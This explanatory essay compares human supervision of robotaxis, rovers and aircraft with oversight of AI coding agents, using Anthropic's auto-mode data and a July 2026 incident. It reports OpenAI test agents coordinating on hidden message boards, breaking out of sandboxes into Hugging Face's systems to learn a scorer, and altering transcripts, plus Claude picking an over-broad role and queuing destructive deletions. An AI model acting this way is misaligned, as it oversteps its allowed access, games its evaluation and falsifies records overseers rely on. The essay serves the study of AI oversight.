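Much of the political argument concerns where the assistants work. About half of Waymo's are in the Philippines, and the other six companies have all of theirs in the United States. Markey believes overseas staff could endanger safety, privacy and national security, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The longer signal delay, which his office emphasizes, is the weaker part of his case, because an extra 100 milliseconds each way hardly matters when an assistant takes several seconds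 to answer.

Whether assistants know the local road rules is a better reason for concern. Waymo requires its assistants in the Philippines to have a Philippine driver's license, but not an American one. It trains them on American road rules and retests all its assistants every six months. A team based entirely in the United States handles the most complex incidents, including collisions. Testing assistants on each type of request is probably a better measure of their competence than a general driver's license. But outsiders cannot see the results of those tests, while anyone can check whether a company requires a license.

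Working hours also vary. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours, with ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Remote assistants have no common limit on their hours, although controllers in American airport towers do.

Senator Edward J. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is preparing a bill, according to a statement from his office. Cummings, now at George Mason University, also wants regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote staff (*Insurance Journal's Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). San Francisco wants California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, joint exercises with the fire and police departments, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long. Waymo voluntarily released its totals for the day of the power cut but keeps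 the detailed records confidential, so the city cannot tell which fire stations or ambulance routes Waymo's cars are most likely to block.

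## Control rooms for AI agents

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from cars that otherwise drive themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, was at first supervised more strictly. The user had to approve each action before the agent carried it out, which is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. By late 2026 many users had moved to looser supervision. They approve a plan, let one or more agents work, interrupt if something looks wrong, and review the result.

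### Approving single actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops. In the months around the start of 2026, half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

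New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they still monitor the agent actively. They may also interrupt more because they give it harder tasks, which go wrong more often.

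Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These averages are reassuring but uncertain, because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic could see only single actions, not whole tasks. People were also less involved in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot. They had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

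A person can be involved without checking anything. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes. A plan concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, whereas a single command may concern details of code the user did not write.

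A research vendor tested the quality of these approvals for Anthropic with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Its published totals imply these results:

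| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, while auto mode caught 89 percent. The testers got worse with time, refusing about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Requiring both checks would have helped very little, raising the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

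The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But the users had chosen the mode themselves, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

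Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests do not make people safe. He points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's other safety results. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

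### Watching several agents

People who no longer approve each action can run several agents at once. In *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, the center director Sverker Janson mentions having seven agents open in parallel, each in its own text window. His colleague Laurynas Adomaitis says this works but calls the interface "very poor". The windows do not show how far each agent has got or how one agent's work affects another's.

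Some products already offer a more central view. OpenAI has released Symphony, a specification for turning an issue tracker (a software team's list of tasks and bugs) into a control panel for coding agents. People add tasks, and the agents write, review and test the code. The task list records what people asked for, but a supervisor also needs to know how the agents are carrying it out.

Adomaitis has explored a design based on strategy games, in which a player commands many units on a map and can group, stop or redirect them. In a follow-up post, Adomaitis writes that a good control room would separate work that can continue, work that needs adjusting, and decisions that need real thought. In mission control, specialists do this by reducing many readings to a short report for the flight director. An agent control room would need software to write the reports, and its supervisor would depend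 on their accuracy.

The RISE researchers do not think control requires inspecting every step. In one experiment, several agents worked for two weeks on a large software product with little human involvement. They got stuck in loops when they had to validate every intermediate result fully, and made progress only after the researchers let them continue with imperfect code and repair it later. This policy is good for unreleased code because a later correction undoes the error, but it would be bad for payments or messages to customers.

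Adomaitis compares the supervisor to an experienced project manager, who can tell a project is in trouble without reading every document. The comparison is fair for supervisors who have done the work themselves. Others may never write enough code to develop that sense, and Bainbridge's concern about the next generation of plant operators applies to them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an internal test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being told to. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had disabled some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents.

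The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from OpenAI's longer technical report:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents are using such a board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
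| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI starts a wider investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |

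Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organization Redwood Research studied the agents' behavior. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. Together the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days.

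The agents divided the work among themselves. One issued hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing the test but would give the group information. OpenAI describes one agent that questioned, in its written reasoning, whether an action was within its task, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

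Wijk and colleagues conclude that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had the answer but had obtained it by cheating, and they reasoned as if the scorer would check for this. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

Anyone reading the board as it grew would have faced a new message or file about every six seconds, day and night. But speed does not explain why nobody stopped the agents, because OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI writes that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.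 As with the damage to Columbia, people in the organization had noticed the problem, but nobody with authority acted on it in time.

OpenAI also had software that could have raised the alarm, but had not switched it on for these tests. The software monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but engineers improved their monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate is a poor guide to how well the software would detect something new.

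### Where agents differ from older machines

Several conditions helped people control the older machines. AI agents meet some of them, and developers could build agents to meet others:

| Condition | Older example | AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | A bone-milling robot follows a plan for one bone | Could meet it, if developers set firm limits |
| Predictable behavior | A thermostat responds in the same way every day | Do not meet it |
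| Time to intervene | Rover drivers can study a fault for a day | Meet it for unreleased work, but often not for actions with immediate effects |
| A safe way to stop | A rover can wait on firm ground | Usually meet it |
| Displays that show the true state | Radar shows a controller where aircraft are | Do not reliably meet it, but could come closer |
| Trained operators | Air traffic controllers need certification | Could meet it, but users need no training |
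| A workable ratio of people to machines | The FAA's old table set the alert threshold at no more than 18 aircraft per sector | Do not meet it in large fleets without automated monitoring |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB investigates air accidents | Could meet it, but investigators need the company's permission |

To bound a task, a developer has to limit what the agent can reach and say when it should give up. ExploitGym didn't say when to give up. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these were impossible. The 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Perseverance stops if none of its possible paths passes the safety check, whereas the agents kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

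Their behavior was also hard to predict from other settings. OpenAI later tested how likely a model was to attack the systems around it during ExploitGym. The likelihood could fall more than a hundredfold when engineers added the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This is good news for customers, but a supervisor can't assume an agent will behave as well in a new setting as it did in the last one.

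How long a person has to intervene depends mostly on when an action takes effect. A programmer can spend an afternoon reviewing code that an agent wrote in 45 seconds, if nobody is using it yet. A command that deletes data may leave no time. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of processes and had queued deletions that would have destroyed other people's training runs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a person watching the session could have interrupted only after the damage had begun.

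Stopping an agent is usually safe because half-finished code can wait, unlike a half-finished operation. It also seems to have been effective against the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Many of their runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended at the same time early on July 12, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators could not establish why the runs ended.

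Clearing the first message board had a less lasting effect. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that built the second board came from a model that had trained while the first was in use. That model had probably learned to look for other agents before the company removed the messages.

### What supervisors can see

A control room is useful only if its displays are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered about 7 percent of the transcripts examined to show a different command from the one the agent had run. All the alterations found were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. The agents' reasoning was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people, but a person reading the transcripts would still have read false entries.

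The older cases also include misleading displays. Mission control's screens looked normal during most of Columbia's last flight, and the console near Nogales gave its pilot a warning that he misunderstood. Engineers can fix such faults once they find them, but an AI agent that has learned to get a high score by any available means may look for a way around the fix.

Developers can make the record more reliable by keeping it where agents cannot change it. The agents at OpenAI could alter how new actions appeared, but the investigators found no sign that any had rewritten earlier entries in the main record by July 13. Logging each action from outside the agent's sandbox would make false entries harder to create, unless the agent also broke into the logging system.

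Supervisors also need to know how to act on accurate information. People who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to a report by Anthropic, so many get plenty of practice. But nobody has to pass a test or rehearse failures before supervising an agent. The OpenAI staff who responded on June 27 had found the message board and traced it to the right test. But they had no rule for which alarms required them to stop, like those Kranz's team wrote before Apollo 11.

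### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If each supervisor oversaw 20 agents, roughly the number of cars that one of Cruise's assistants covered, Anthropic would need 1,500 supervisors on every shift. Covering all 168 hours of the week would take about 6,300 supervisors working 40 hours each.

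Even that ratio may be too optimistic. Running seven agents strained Janson's interface, and with seven agents per person the company would need almost 4,300 people per shift. By the fan-out formula, one person could handle ten agents if each worked for 45 minutes and then needed five minutes of review, but very few of Claude Code's turns last 45 minutes.

Anthropic relies on software for nearly all of this supervision. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the company's figures, which describe a series of filters:

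| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Agent decisions that Anthropic analyzed for August | More than 1 billion |
| Share blocked by a monitor that checks every action beforehand | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged afterward for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases sent to people | About 50 a week |

If all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. A supervisor with 20 agents would have to judge a decision every four seconds. The monitor blocked about 21,000 decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day, which would also be a lot for a small team to investigate. Fifty cases a week is manageable, and people can spend hours on each.

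The weak point is that people depend on software to choose which flagged transcripts they see, about one in every 2,000. The numbers of blocks and cases don't measure how much harmful activity the monitors miss. To estimate that, people would have to check a random sample of transcripts that no monitor had flagged, or plant known violations and count how many the system found. Auto mode's results with planted commands are useful for this reason, despite their other limits.

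Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's proposal that AI companies publish how much agent activity they monitor, how long reviews take and how often monitors flag something. These figures would have exposed OpenAI's failure to monitor its ExploitGym tests. But readers could not use them to tell a company with well-behaved agents from one with poor monitors, because both would report few flags.

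Any ratio also works only if agents cause trouble at different times. At OpenAI, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them joined it. The power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's assistants because many cars asked for help at once. Agents that influence one another can cause trouble at the same time without any outside event, and they may not ask for help.

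### The limits of an invited investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for their analysis, worth about $400,000. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, most of which closely followed a list METR had published earlier. OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read were from July 7 or later. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37.

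The investigators describe OpenAI as open and helpful. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders when editing the report. The NTSB does not face this risk, because an airline cannot choose whether the board investigates a crash.

The agreed questions did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how it planned to repair them, or how the behavior had arisen in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had argued for examining training too and acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did, but mostly OpenAI's own account of why nobody stopped them. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*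 wanted laws requiring investigations of severe enough incidents, with the same level of access and editorial freedom as the NTSB.

The three investigators could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". Even an investigator with full legal powers would have to do the same and then check the agents' findings by hand.

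### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It also began moving its riskier work into more isolated sandboxes.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The company is also changing how it rewards models so that they learn to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

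Its new emergency rule addresses the mistake of June 27. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The managers of Columbia's flight had expected engineers to prove that there was a danger, but under this rule, staff should stop if they are unsure. Even so, 700 agents that each acted once a minute would take 21,000 more actions in those 30 minutes.

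OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases automatically. People would then no longer decide when to stop, as with Perseverance's safety checks, but they could still decide when to restart. This division makes sense because restarting, unlike stopping, can wait. On July 7 OpenAI resumed its tests without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the attack followed within days.

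Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organizations inside the company. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that they would have access to systems and data comparable to an employee's. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that they would verify safety practices and report incidents. Evaluators already inside the company could notice a warning like the one OpenAI's staff saw in May, instead of reconstructing it in August. But the arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it unless a law or a binding contract required it to continue. Ghaffary reports that President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

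### Permissions, undo and logs

Advocates of human control can reasonably reply that the incident shows what happens when a company leaves out the controls they recommend. Shneiderman asks for small, reversible steps and audit trails. Cohoon (2026), who studies software users at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, applies similar principles to AI: people should be able to see the likely consequences before an agent acts, stop or undo its work easily, and get results in a form they can easily judge. Programmers can already inspect the exact lines an agent wants to change and use version control to restore the earlier code.

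The same reasoning favors narrow permissions, such as letting an agent read a company's bills but not change anything. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode detected that the role exceeded the request. A system that never let Claude assign that role would have been safer still, since it would not have depended on detecting the problem.

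Simulating an agent's actions, as JPL does with each rover drive, lets people find mistakes before the agent acts. Logs kept out of the agent's reach let people reconstruct what happened. These measures suit agents better than constant approval does, because they do not require a person to pay attention at the right second.

The events at OpenAI also show where these measures can fail. The company had limited the agents' permissions, but the agents got around the limits through previously unknown weaknesses. ExploitGym was a kind of rehearsal, and the harm came from agents leaving it. The agents disguised some of their log entries, and no undo button can retrieve data that someone has already copied. So developers need several independent measures, and people have to watch for the first one to fail, a signal that OpenAI had in May.

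The ability to undo actions also becomes less of a safeguard as the number of agents grows. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8 percent of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a thousand actions would include eight that nobody could undo, and a billion would include 8 million. A person's approval is most valuable for these actions, provided that the person sees few enough of them to think about each one.

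### Whether an agent is "just a tool"

The argument over whether computers should be partners or instruments is older than AI agents. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces it to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined working with a computer as with a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wanted computers to extend what people could do. Shneiderman sides with Engelbart.

In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2026) quotes messages he exchanged with Chirag Shah, an information scientist who had written about AI agents. Shneiderman told Shah that only people have goals and intentions and that any computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)". He thinks the word "agent" makes machines sound human and causes many of the misconceptions that Shah had described.

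Shah agreed that AI systems are tools by nature but thought that calling them tools could understate their effects. "A hammer does not reshape what users believe they know," he wrote. He argued that AI systems can do this, and that they can also weaken people's motivation to learn and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency. He preferred the term "supertool". The two therefore disagree more about whether calling AI a tool makes people careful enough than about what AI is.

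Shneiderman proposed adding control panels to chatbots. ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles, he writes, but most users do not know about them. Buttons, menus and sliders would show people their options and let them easily reverse a choice. These controls would help a user tell an agent what to do, but they would help less 40 minutes later, when the agent has made hundreds of choices that no panel listed. Ryen White, a researcher in the field, wrote to Shneiderman after the lecture that questions of control were especially interesting now that AI can carry out long, complex tasks.

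A stronger objection than Shah's is that a system that chooses its own means, or misreports them, differs in kind from a tele-bot. The first half of this objection is too broad, because it also applies to Perseverance, which chooses its own path. But the rover can choose only among ways of driving to a waypoint, while an agent with general access to a computer can choose any action the computer allows, which may include changing its own limits. A developer can narrow that difference by giving the agent less access, but this makes the agent less useful.

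Misreporting is harder to fit into Shneiderman's picture. Surgeons, pilots and rover drivers assume that their machines are not working against their instruments. After OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found in early July, the agents found new ones within days, and some then altered the records of their own actions. Agents can do this without having intentions in the human sense, so Shneiderman may be right about their nature. But engineers have to protect the controls and logs from the agents themselves, a problem the builders of the da Vinci and the Mars rovers never had.
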